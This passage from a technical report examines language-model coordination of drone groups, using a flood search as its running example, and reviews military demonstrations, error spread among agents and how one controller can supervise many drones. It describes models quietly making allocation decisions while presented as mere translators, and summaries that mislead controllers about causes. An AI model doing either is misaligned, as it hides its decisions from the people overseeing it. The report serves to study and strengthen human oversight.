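When a check fails or an answer is late, the drones need a default action that doesn't require working out what went wrong. The planning system in *MultiUAV-Plat* executes a few actions, observes the result and then decides whether to continue, retry or replan. It limits the number of retries and, when uncertainty is high, defaults to hovering, returning home or landing.

With this system, the drones completed 57.9% of tasks, compared with 30.6% for a simpler agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. The share of tasks that failed every check fell from 32.4% to 12.9%. But the two systems differed in several ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of retries or safe defaults. The platform also told the planning system whether a task had passed, which nobody could do in a real flood.

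Returning home by default may keep a drone safe, but it leaves a site unsearched, and landing by default may put the drone in the water. Each site should therefore stay open in the record until a drone has been there and the evidence supports closing it. If Drone 2 returns early, for example, the pumping station should remain on the controller's list.

### Measuring whether groups correct more than they spread

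Xie and colleagues provide a way to express the dispute in numbers. Let $\beta$ be the probability that an agent adopts a false claim in one round because of another agent that holds it. Let $\delta$ be the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a round. In their model, a new error initially grows if

$$\beta\rho > \delta,$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the agents are connected. (Formally, it is the spectral radius of the matrix that shows which agents read which others' messages.) When $n$ agents all read one another, $\rho = n-1$. When $n$ drones exchange messages only with a central planner, $\rho = \sqrt{n}$.

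Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. In a dialogue among four drones, an error grows unless each agent has at least a 30% chance of dropping it per round. With a central planner, the threshold is 20%. For 20 drones, the threshold is about 45% with a central planner and 190% in a full dialogue, so in the dialogue even immediate correction couldn't stop the initial growth. These figures assume that $\beta$ is the same in both designs and stays constant as the group grows. The rule fails for a one-way chain of agents, where $\rho$ is zero but an error can still reach everyone further down.

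When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their software agents, $\delta$ never exceeded 0.025, so the agents hardly ever dropped the planted claim. Drones might drop false claims more often because they can go and look. The organisers of a field test could place dummies at some sites and misleading objects, such as warm sacks under a tarpaulin, at others. After each round of messages, software would compare every agent's claims with what is at each site. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a similar method for software agents, splitting their answers into single claims and tracking errors from one agent to the next. The drone test should rely on the known contents of the sites rather than on a language model as judge, since *MAESTRO* found that such judges can disagree about why a run failed.

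The organisers would count how often a message or a second look leads an agent to drop a false claim, how often a message leads an agent to adopt one, and how often agents abandon true claims. On some flights, they would use the same drones and sensors but stop the agents from reading each other's observations, to measure how many errors the drones correct without communicating. The group corrects more errors than it spreads if communication reduces the number of false claims left at the end without making the drones miss more of the dummies. Each mission should count once in the statistics, because a single false entry can mislead every drone on the same flight.

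## What have military and commercial demonstrations shown?

Most public evidence about larger drone groups comes from press releases and short videos, which rarely reveal what coordinated the aircraft.

Suppose a company films the flood search from above. Four drones leave the car park, visit all six sites and land again, and nobody touches the controls. Three very different systems could produce that video, and the company could truthfully say of each that the flight took place without human intervention. An engineer could have written every route the day before. A solver could have picked one of the 60,480 possible plans just before take-off. Or a language model could have read the controller's instruction, assigned the sites and changed the plan when Drone 4 found warm patches on the care home roof.

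To judge such a claim, a buyer needs to know what the language model did, what people had already decided, how many drones flew, and who checked the result.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

The largest public effort is a US contest to build an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that must turn a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for uncrewed vehicles of any make. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit announced it on 13 January in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), with up to $100 million in awards.

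Companies had until 25 January to apply. The contest consists of increasingly difficult rounds called sprints, and a company that fails one is eliminated. Those that perform well can move straight to contracts for wider use.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, said he wanted people to command vehicles "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A solver needs much the same information, so a hybrid design and a central planner could fit this description equally well. Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why, but he didn't specify which decisions the human has to make.

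Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes an example command from the contest guidance, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". The person has already chosen the vehicles and the formation, so a language model only has to recognise the phrase and call the right function, and a formula can calculate the positions.

Another example is a command for the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This is harder because something has to recognise a threat and choose a response, which the command leaves out. The controller of the flood search could create the same problem by typing, "Wait at the car park unless the water reaches the road." If it does, the drones might fly home, film the road or move to higher ground. A safe system would ask the controller before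 take-off which of these to do.

The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work when contact comes and goes, and it may eventually have to run without any access to a data centre. That would rule out the largest models unless the military carried a powerful computer with it. The operator's screen must also give a realistic picture of which vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". If Drone 3 lost contact behind the hill near the farm, the screen should stop showing it as under command and show when it last made contact and what it will do on its own.

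On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, and described software that lets one operator direct a mixed drone fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles.

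The department says it will publish the results when the contest ends. Early reports described a six-month contest, which would have ended in the summer. The department's November announcement, as relayed by Newsroom America, doesn't include the competitors' names, how many vehicles one operator directed, how often the software failed or whether any entry used a language model. Until the results come out, the contest shows that the US military wants this capability and is testing for it, but not that anyone has achieved it.

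Reports also differ on how much the software should do without a person. Bloomberg said the aim was drone groups that can make decisions and carry out missions "without human intervention". In the November announcement, a Navy SEAL working on the programme said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Both could be accurate if one person gives an order and nobody then directs the individual vehicles. But an orchestrator that passes that person's orders to the whole fleet is closer to a central planner than to drones that organise themselves, so a successful entry wouldn't necessarily support the case for peer dialogue.

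### OpenAI's part in the contest

In February, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's technology was part of at least two successful entries in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. The report, which the Los Angeles Times republished as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, relies mainly on unnamed sources. Two of them said the technology would only translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions and would not be used to operate the drones, integrate weapons or decide what to attack.

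Bloomberg also reviewed a document from one entry, dated 25 January. It divides the work among several companies:

- Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, leads the entry and provides the interface and some digital commands.
- Sierra Nevada Corporation integrates the parts.
- Noda AI provides the "orchestration" software that controls the drones.
- OpenAI provides command and control for "Mission Control".

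This broadly supports the unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg text syndicated on ArcaMax, the document limits OpenAI's role to converting voice and other instructions into digital ones. But a diagram in the document places OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, in a box labelled "Orchestrator", and "command and control" can mean more than translation. The document is also a proposal, so it describes what the companies intended to build rather than what flew.

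An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company hadn't submitted its own bid and that its involvement would be "only cursory", in Bloomberg's paraphrase. Two partners had chosen to include its open-source model. The spokesperson said OpenAI would ensure that any use of its tools followed its policies. That may be hard to check, because a partner can run an open model on its own computers without sending OpenAI the commands or the answers.

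Several of Bloomberg's sources said the idea of connecting chatbots to weapons alarmed even some defence officials. The concern was that generative AI would control how the drones behave instead of only translating commands. Several sources also worried that a model could turn speech into operational decisions with no person in the loop.

A model translating commands can easily end up making decisions too. One of the Pentagon's sample commands is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where a USV is an uncrewed boat. It states which vehicles should move, how far and in what direction, so a model can translate it without adding much. In the flood search, "Drone 2, go to the pumping station" is equally complete. But "Take another look at the care home" doesn't name a drone, so a model that fills in "Drone 2" has allocated the task itself.

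An engineer could restrict the model to translating instructions by letting it fill in only what the person stated. If the person didn't specify a drone, ordinary software would leave the drone's number blank, and a solver or the controller would choose one. Without such a rule, a company could call its model a translator even though the model made some of the allocation decisions.

### What the other bidders proposed

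Anthropic proposed a larger role for its model, Claude. According to an unnamed person in NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, Claude would have both translated the commander's intent and coordinated the fleet. It wouldn't have chosen what to attack or made decisions about weapons, and people would have been able to monitor the system and stop it. In the terms used for the flood search, people would have supervised a language model that planned for the group. The Pentagon didn't select the bid, so the idea wasn't tested in the contest.

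Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources. According to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a spokesperson later said that Google wanted to focus on projects where its models are most effective, and didn't answer questions about the review.

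UAS Vision lists OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the companies picked to compete in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, though OpenAI has said that only its partners submitted bids. Being picked is weak evidence of what a company's software can do, because the Pentagon chose the companies on the strength of their proposals, before the first phase. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases that begin with software development and only later reach real-world tests.

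### Swarm Forge

A separate Pentagon programme, Swarm Forge, has produced a public video of real drones. Four of them flew in its first experiment on 8 January 2026, with one leading the other three against mock targets. The defence contractor Auterion supplied the coordination software.

The public accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leading drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The narrator may have been describing how the system should eventually work, while Auterion was describing the demonstration itself. Someone who saw only the video could easily conclude, wrongly, that the drones had chosen the targets.

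Breaking Defense doesn't mention a language model in its account of the experiment. The video is less than a minute and a half long, and the military and its supplier provided the description of the flight. The experiment is therefore evidence that software coordinated four drones after a person had chosen the targets, but it is not evidence about language models.

### Scout AI

In February 2026, WIRED reported on a demonstration by Scout AI, a US defence start-up, using a self-driving ground vehicle and two drones. A large language model interpreted a person's written order and delegated the work to smaller models on the vehicles. The smaller models instructed the software that controlled each vehicle's movements.

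This resembles the commander and sub-agents in NAVER's tests, and the language models were more central to the mission than in OpenAI's reported role. But people had already specified in the order how many vehicles to use, what to look for and roughly where it was. Dividing one job between two drones is also much easier than allocating six sites among four drones and revising the plan as reports arrive.

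Scout AI organised the demonstration itself, and a single success is weak evidence of how often the system would work. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, welcomed such experiments but warned against confusing a demonstration with a system that is reliable and secure enough for military use. Language models can behave unpredictably, which makes reliability hard to verify.

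The company says its technology is designed to follow the US military's rules of engagement and the law of war. But only repeated tests can show how often it does, including when an order is ambiguous or a camera misidentifies something.

Scout AI's system may have had an outside test since then. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, lists Scout AI, Auterion, Noda AI and Palantir among the 25 companies that the Pentagon chose from 133 submissions for an event in Florida from 22 to 26 June. The selected companies could either demonstrate their systems or observe, so the list doesn't show that Scout AI flew anything there or that its system worked.

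### Light shows, Atlas and Swarmer

The other drone groups that people often cite as evidence of this kind of coordination don't show a language model coordinating anything in their public demonstrations. Some of these groups are much larger than Scout AI's.

Drone light shows use pre-programmed routes and central control, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. A show with a thousand drones can therefore involve less decision-making than a search with four. A language model can help design a show, as SwarmGPT did, but only before the drones take off.

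Chinese state media have presented a military system called Atlas, in which one command vehicle can reportedly control up to 96 drones. That number is a claimed capacity, not the number flown in a test with published results. The drones may well adjust to one another in flight, but conventional algorithms can do that without a language model, as the auction and formation methods described earlier show.

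Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, has better evidence of practical use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used the company's software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that people still decided whether to attack. Repeated use in a war is a more demanding test than a company's own demonstration, but the evidence still comes mainly from the people who make and use the software. It also supports only a general claim about autonomous coordination, because the reporting does not attribute the coordination to a language model.

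TechRadar sets a high standard for calling a group of military drones a "swarm". Each drone must share information, adapt to losses and help make decisions, with no single point of failure. TechRadar concludes that groups held to this standard aren't yet dependable in combat. Software could meet the standard without a language model, and a language model could plan for a group that falls well short of it. A demonstration that drones can operate as a swarm therefore isn't necessarily evidence that a language model can coordinate them, or vice versa.

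### A civil claim

GoodAI, an AI company in Prague, promotes groups of drones for civil jobs such as guarding and inspecting sites. It says language models help the drones interpret instructions and what they observe. This is close to what the rescue service would need.

The evidence comes from GoodAI's own descriptions and demonstrations, and no independent test of them appears to be public. That doesn't mean the claims are false, since most small companies have little reason to pay for a formal trial before a customer asks for one. The rescue service is in a good position to ask, because a civil test has no military secrets to protect. It could ask GoodAI to search for hidden dummies, as in the outdoor test described earlier.

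### What a demonstration would have to disclose

For a claim that a language model coordinated a drone group without human intervention, the organisers would need to publish the following:

- **What people prepared.** This includes the exact instruction, the map, any routes or code written in advance and the limits on what the drones could do. If the flood instruction already matches each drone to a site, the model hasn't allocated anything.
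- **What the model did.** A timed log should contain everything the model received and every answer it gave, along with the changes that other software made. The organisers should name the model and say where it ran.
- **What people did during the flight.** The log should count every approval, correction and takeover, including those by a safety pilot outside the picture. Four drones flying for 25 minutes make 100 drone-minutes, so five corrections would mean one every 20 drone-minutes.
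- **How many drones flew at once.** Simulated aircraft and drones that waited on the ground don't count.
- **Every attempt.** The organisers should decide beforehand what counts as a success, then report the failures and abandoned flights as well.
- **Who checked the result.** Someone independent of the company should know what was at each site and keep a separate record of the drones' positions.

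The number of attempts matters because a video can show the best one. If a system succeeds only 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten flights is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A company whose system succeeds in only 20% of flights would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one good video in ten tries. A long run without failures is more convincing. If a system succeeds in all of 10 flights, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 flights without a failure, the lower limit rises to about 90%. These figures assume that the flights are independent and that test conditions resemble those of actual use.

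The organisers should also include a change the company can't prepare for. Ten minutes into the flood search, an outsider could close the caravan park and place a heated dummy at the pumping station. Pre-programmed routes would fail this test. A solver might pass it, so the organisers should also fly a version without the language model for comparison, just as the test of weak links needs an auction.

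Armed forces could disclose most of this without revealing where they flew or what equipment they used. For the orchestrator contest, even a short table listing vehicles per operator, attempts, success rate and required human interventions would help.

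## Can one person supervise many drones?

If the Pentagon publishes the number of vehicles per operator, readers will learn how many drones one person can send out, but not whether that person can notice a mistake in time to stop it. An operator might keep 20 drones busy and still miss the one that is descending towards a crowded roof.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it along with neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot working properly again. The formula is

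$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

If a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the controller's time, fan-out is $120/20 + 1 = 7$. The controller spends 20 seconds on one drone and 20 on each of the other six, by which time the first one needs attention again. (The earlier limit of six is lower because new changes of plan kept arriving even if the controller hadn't dealt with the last one.)

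Reported fan-outs vary widely, so a value measured on one system is a poor guide to the value for another. In a simulated rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, each robot took about 43% of the person's time with planning and 60% without it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that an earlier study by Olsen and Wood found little benefit from adding simulated robots beyond about eight, but that some tasks have no such plateau.

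The formula also assumes the operator is ready whenever a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added to it the time vehicles spend waiting for their operator. In their simulation, this cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main cause of delay was loss of situation awareness, an accurate picture of what the vehicles were doing and what would happen next. Capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator only had to handle exceptions.

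In the flood search, the controller might need 20 seconds to work out where a drone is and why it has stopped, and another 20 to solve the problem. Each interaction then takes 40 seconds, and fan-out falls from 7 to 4.

### Twenty drones and one controller

Suppose the flood spreads and the rescue service puts 20 drones in the air. If each drone needs one 20-second approval every 120 seconds, together they create 400 seconds of work in that time, and the service would need at least four controllers to keep up. If the software refers only one decision in ten to a controller, the work falls to 40 seconds, a third of one controller's time.

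That average is manageable only if the referrals are spread out. If smoke drifts across the town and all 20 drones send referrals at once, the controller has 400 seconds of work again, and the last drone waits more than six minutes for attention.

The software also has to refer the right tenth of decisions to the controller. At this rate, 20 drones make 250 decisions in 25 minutes. Suppose ten of these would cause harm. The software refers 25 decisions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the controller rejects six of those eight. Four harmful actions still go ahead, two that the controller approved and two that the software didn't refer. A more attentive controller could have prevented only the two that were referred. A language model that chooses what to refer could miss a flaw when it makes a decision and miss it again when it chooses whether to refer that decision, so fixed rules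 should always send some decisions to the controller, such as low descents near people.

A supervisor can also reduce the work by deciding for several drones at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that giving one command to several robots spreads the interaction time across them. With four groups of five drones, one 20-second approval per group takes 80 seconds out of every 120. But one wrong approval can misdirect five drones.

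### Experiments with people

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent experiment on group size. Six experienced pilots each supervised groups of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Their mixed-reality headsets showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site. Conventional software planned the routes, and the pilots stepped in when problems arose, such as a drone losing its GPS position.

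The researchers froze the simulation three times in each seven-minute session, hid the display and asked questions. These covered both the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next, and the drones themselves, such as how many had stopped and why. The table shows average results. Awareness is scored out of 1, and the pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
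|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When pilots supervised 10 drones instead of 5, their awareness of drone status was about a quarter lower, but each drone inspected almost as many points. Judged only by the inspection results, the pilots would have seemed to be coping well with 10.

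Xu and colleagues estimated that one person could keep 10.6 drones working, a measure called fan-out. They treat this figure as an upper bound because delays and real danger would make supervision harder. At roughly that group size, the pilots had already lost track of much of what could go wrong, so fan-out doesn't show how many drones a person can keep safe.

The fall in output at 15 drones is harder to interpret because some drones may have had little left to inspect. Together, they covered about 480 of the 532 available points.

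The pilots tended to intervene and improve routes when they had five drones, but with 15 they relied more on the automation and mostly reacted to problems. One pilot considered five comfortable and ten a stretch, and said, "15 I only do in a simulator". The study involved only six pilots and a routine inspection, so its results are at best a rough guide to an emergency.

Changes in group size can matter too. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload.

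Small changes in group size between clips had little effect on accuracy. But when the group grew by eight drones, viewers identified the missing drone's colour less accurately than when the size stayed the same. When the group shrank slightly, the viewers' workload tended to stay high. If a neighbouring service lends the flood search eight drones, adding them a few at a time would be sensible. The test differs greatly from real supervision, though, because software can usually report a missing drone and the viewers had nothing else to do.

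In the largest field study, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answers its title with "Yes!" They studied two people who took turns commanding a mix of drones and ground robots in a US military exercise in 2021. Some sessions had more than 100 vehicles, including simulated ones. The commanders used a virtual-reality display and mostly gave instructions to groups of vehicles. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

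An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from measures such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and classified 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers set visual workload to a fixed average from a model. That part of the estimate would not have shown sudden visual overload, even though the commanders worked mainly with a visual display.

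Both commanders had also been on the project team since 2017, and other people watched the vehicles in the field and changed their batteries. The study shows that an expert with a support team can direct a very large group. But its objective measures covered only workload, so a low figure could mean either that the commander had everything under control or that the commander had stopped noticing some problems.

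### Accepting the machine's answer

None of these three experiments tested whether people would reject a bad plan that a machine recommended. They therefore did not measure automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it.

The flood example shows how the habit could form. If 240 of the 250 decisions are harmless, a controller who approves everything without reading it is right 96% of the time. Skipping the reading also saves 20 seconds per decision when other drones are waiting. The ten harmful proposals look much like the rest, so the controller may approve them out of habit.

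Xu and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who are less involved in a task become less able to intervene in time. They also warn of mode errors, in which a system does something its operator doesn't expect. For example, the controller might think Drone 2 is waiting for instructions when it is still in automatic mode and about to leave for the next site.

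An alert about one problem can draw the controller's attention away from everything else. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, call this attention tunnelling. The controller might respond quickly to a flashing battery warning for Drone 7 but not notice that three drones are searching the same street. The screen should therefore keep the whole group visible during an alert. An early version of FleetScape automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler movement.

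### TACOS and its levels of control

Language-model interfaces let a pilot give short instructions to a whole group of drones, which could reduce interaction time. *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025), from the Polytechnic University of Milan, lets one pilot choose how much to delegate. The pilot can command a single drone ("Alfa, take off"), direct the group to split up and surround a place, or give it a goal such as finding a lost dog. The pilot gives all three kinds of command in the same conversation, so they can delegate a search and later take back control of one drone.

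A language model called the Coordinator turns the instruction into a list of tasks and explains the plan. Another model, called the Supervisor, repeatedly checks the state of the group and gives each drone its next action. Conventional software flies the drones. If a drone fails or a new one joins, the Coordinator automatically makes a new plan. The pilot can also ask for a new plan at any time, but the paper describes no step in which the pilot has to approve it, so in this report's terms TACOS uses human supervision, not approval.

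Nazzari and colleagues tested the system with 6, 12 and 20 simulated drones, then flew three real ones indoors with motion capture. They repeated the lost-dog mission ten times. The drones always began by searching the parks. When the pilot then asked the system to keep watching the dog and notify its owner, it sometimes assigned two drones to the dog instead of one. Either choice could be reasonable, but this variation makes it harder for a pilot to predict what the group will do.

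The two models took 9.3 and 6.0 seconds on average to answer. If an instruction has to pass through both, the delay is about 15 seconds, which may be acceptable for a new search plan but not for an urgent correction.

The TACOS paper argues that delegation reduces the pilot's workload, but its tests measured how well the system completed tasks, not how hard the pilot had to work. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) warns that people may feel less in control and trust the robots less when the robots lead the coordination and their decisions are unclear.

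Other interfaces make the model's interpretation easier to check. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that transcribes speech, uses a small model to resolve words that sound alike, and turns the result into fixed fields. It can also split a sentence such as "Go to the farm and inspect the roof" into two commands. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) presents a proof of concept that converts ordinary language into structured calls to other software.

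Showing these fields before a drone moves would let the controller catch a misheard "Drone 2", but the fields wouldn't show whether Drone 2 is the right choice for the job.

### Do readable messages and summaries help?

An operator can't read every message among 20 drones, so a short summary is attractive. Merritt and colleagues describe a prototype in which five language-model agents divide the work. One interprets the operator's command, another finds places on the map, and a third selects drones and proposes their movements, which the operator previews and approves. After each command, a Summarizer Agent describes what was done and the resulting state of the system.

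The summary also goes into the system's memory, where the planning agent uses it to understand later instructions. If the operator says "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone", the summary helps the agent work out which drone "it" means. Merritt and colleagues have demonstrated the prototype with real ground vehicles and drones, but their position paper doesn't measure how accurate the summaries are or whether they help operators.

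A summary can mislead even when every sentence is true. Suppose software cancels Drone 2's flight to the pumping station because a power line blocks the route, and the planner sends the drone to the care home instead. The summary might read, "Drone 2 has moved to the care home to check four possible survivors. The pumping station remains on the list." The controller would reasonably assume that the flight to the pumping station is only delayed. If the planner relies on the same summary, it may send Drone 1 along the blocked route.

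A summary can also give the wrong cause. If it wrongly attributes the change to low battery, the controller may send a drone with a full battery into the same problem. A fluent explanation makes the error harder to spot because nothing seems to be missing.

TACOS provides some evidence that explanations written before an action can be useful. When Nazzari and colleagues stopped passing the Coordinator's explanation to the second model, success fell at all three group sizes. The explanation therefore helped the second model carry out the plan, which a summary written afterwards could not have done. This result does not show that the explanation gave the true reason for the plan or helped a person judge it.

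Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose that software interpret commands, recognize objects and position drones in separate steps. If a drone followed the wrong car, the operator could then see whether the software had misunderstood the words, tracked the wrong object or sent the drone to the wrong position. Krishnan and Ting haven't tested the proposal, but a record of each step would give a supervisor more to check than a single explanation.

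For the flood search, ordinary software should record the cause of each change, such as "route rejected: power line", and display it next to the summary. The planner should use the same record. The controller can then use the summary to help decide where to look, and rely on the record and the image for evidence.

### Four ways to intervene

Approving each action gives the controller the most detailed control but takes the most time. With a bounded mission, the controller approves an area, a time limit and a list of permitted tasks, and the drones make decisions within those limits. With alerts on exceptions, software refers only selected cases to the controller. A stop command cancels what a drone is doing.

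| Form of control | What the radio link must provide | What the drone should do if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of single actions | Evidence for the controller and an answer for the drone, each time | Treat silence as refusal, finish any task already approved, then return |
| Approval of a bounded mission | A reliable connection before take-off, and later for any change to the limits | Continue within the stored limits, then return |
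| Alerts on exceptions | Alerts, answers and a regular signal that the link still works | Leave the unresolved action undone and hold or return |
| Stop command | A short, fast message and an acknowledgement from the drone | Stop the task after a set period without contact, then return |

A poor link may deliver a text message but not a photograph, leaving the controller to approve an action without seeing the evidence for it. The software should disable the approval button until the image arrives.

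A mission with limits set in advance suits a large group better because most decisions don't need the communications link, though the limits still have to cover the right things. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes an experiment with the United States and Australia in which a key task was agreeing what drone groups may and may not do. It compares this to giving a soldier orders before an operation, but gives no results on how well people kept control.

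Exception alerts create a different risk, because silence can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the link has failed. Each drone should therefore send a short signal every second or so. In Adams and colleagues' exercise, vehicles periodically lost contact when they had no clear line to the base station, so lost contact is a normal condition to plan for. Krishnan and Ting note that their 2014 system couldn't detect a crashed drone and kept showing its last position on the map, where a controller would see nothing unusual.

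The stop command should bypass the language model. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that spoken corrections such as "stop" require a fast response during flight. A physical button that sends a fixed message would avoid both speech recognition and the 15-second delay in a system like TACOS. The screen should show which drones have acknowledged the message, since any drone that hasn't may still be carrying out its task.

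"Stop" also needs a definition. Cutting the motors could drop a drone on someone, and landing could put it in the water. For the flood search, "stop" could reasonably mean cancelling the task, climbing to a safe height if necessary, hovering briefly and then flying home. The 20 drones should return at different heights so that they don't collide above the car park.

No button can stop a drone that is out of contact, so if the service allows Drone 3 to finish searching the farm behind the hill, it accepts that nobody can stop the drone during those minutes. That is probably reasonable for taking photographs from a safe height, but not for a low descent over people, so a drone should abandon the descent and climb as soon as it loses contact. For a large group, the best combination is probably a mission with fixed limits, separate approval for the few actions that could injure someone, and a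 stop button that works without the model.

### Does the supervisor prevent harm?

Robinson et al. (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, compare human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots in 16 search-and-rescue missions. A similar comparison could show whether a drone supervisor makes a difference, provided the organisers know which decisions are wrong.

Researchers could test controllers in a realistic simulation of a flood search with 5, 10 and 20 drones, so that mistakes injure nobody. Each mission would include a few harmful proposals among many sound ones. For example, the language model might recommend closing a site that no drone has visited, or descending towards people on a roof. The errors would have to be rare, because controllers who expect one every minute will be unusually alert. Some missions would also include a misleading summary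 or a two-minute loss of contact.

Each set of proposals would run under three arrangements:

- The drones act without a supervisor.
- A trained controller can reject proposals and stop drones.
- Software waits as long as a controller typically would, then rejects the same share of proposals at random.

The random arrangement matters because delays and refusals can prevent harm even when they are random. Suppose a controller rejects 20% of all proposals and stops 60% of the harmful ones. Random rejection at the same rate would stop only about 20% of the harmful ones, so the controller is telling good proposals from bad. If the controller also stops only 20%, the benefit comes from doing less, which a simple rule could achieve.

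The organisers would record every harmful action that went ahead, every useful one that the controller blocked, and the time between the first visible sign of a problem and its correction. They would count a correction as successful only if it reached the drone before the harm occurred. They should also count people the drones found too late because a request was waiting for approval.

To detect a fall in harm from 30% of missions to 10%, the organisers need about 62 missions of each kind, as in the proposed flight test of weak links. This figure holds only if each supervised mission has a different controller, since results from the same person aren't independent. If supervised missions cause as much harm as missions under the random arrangement, the controller is accepting responsibility for decisions without making them safer.
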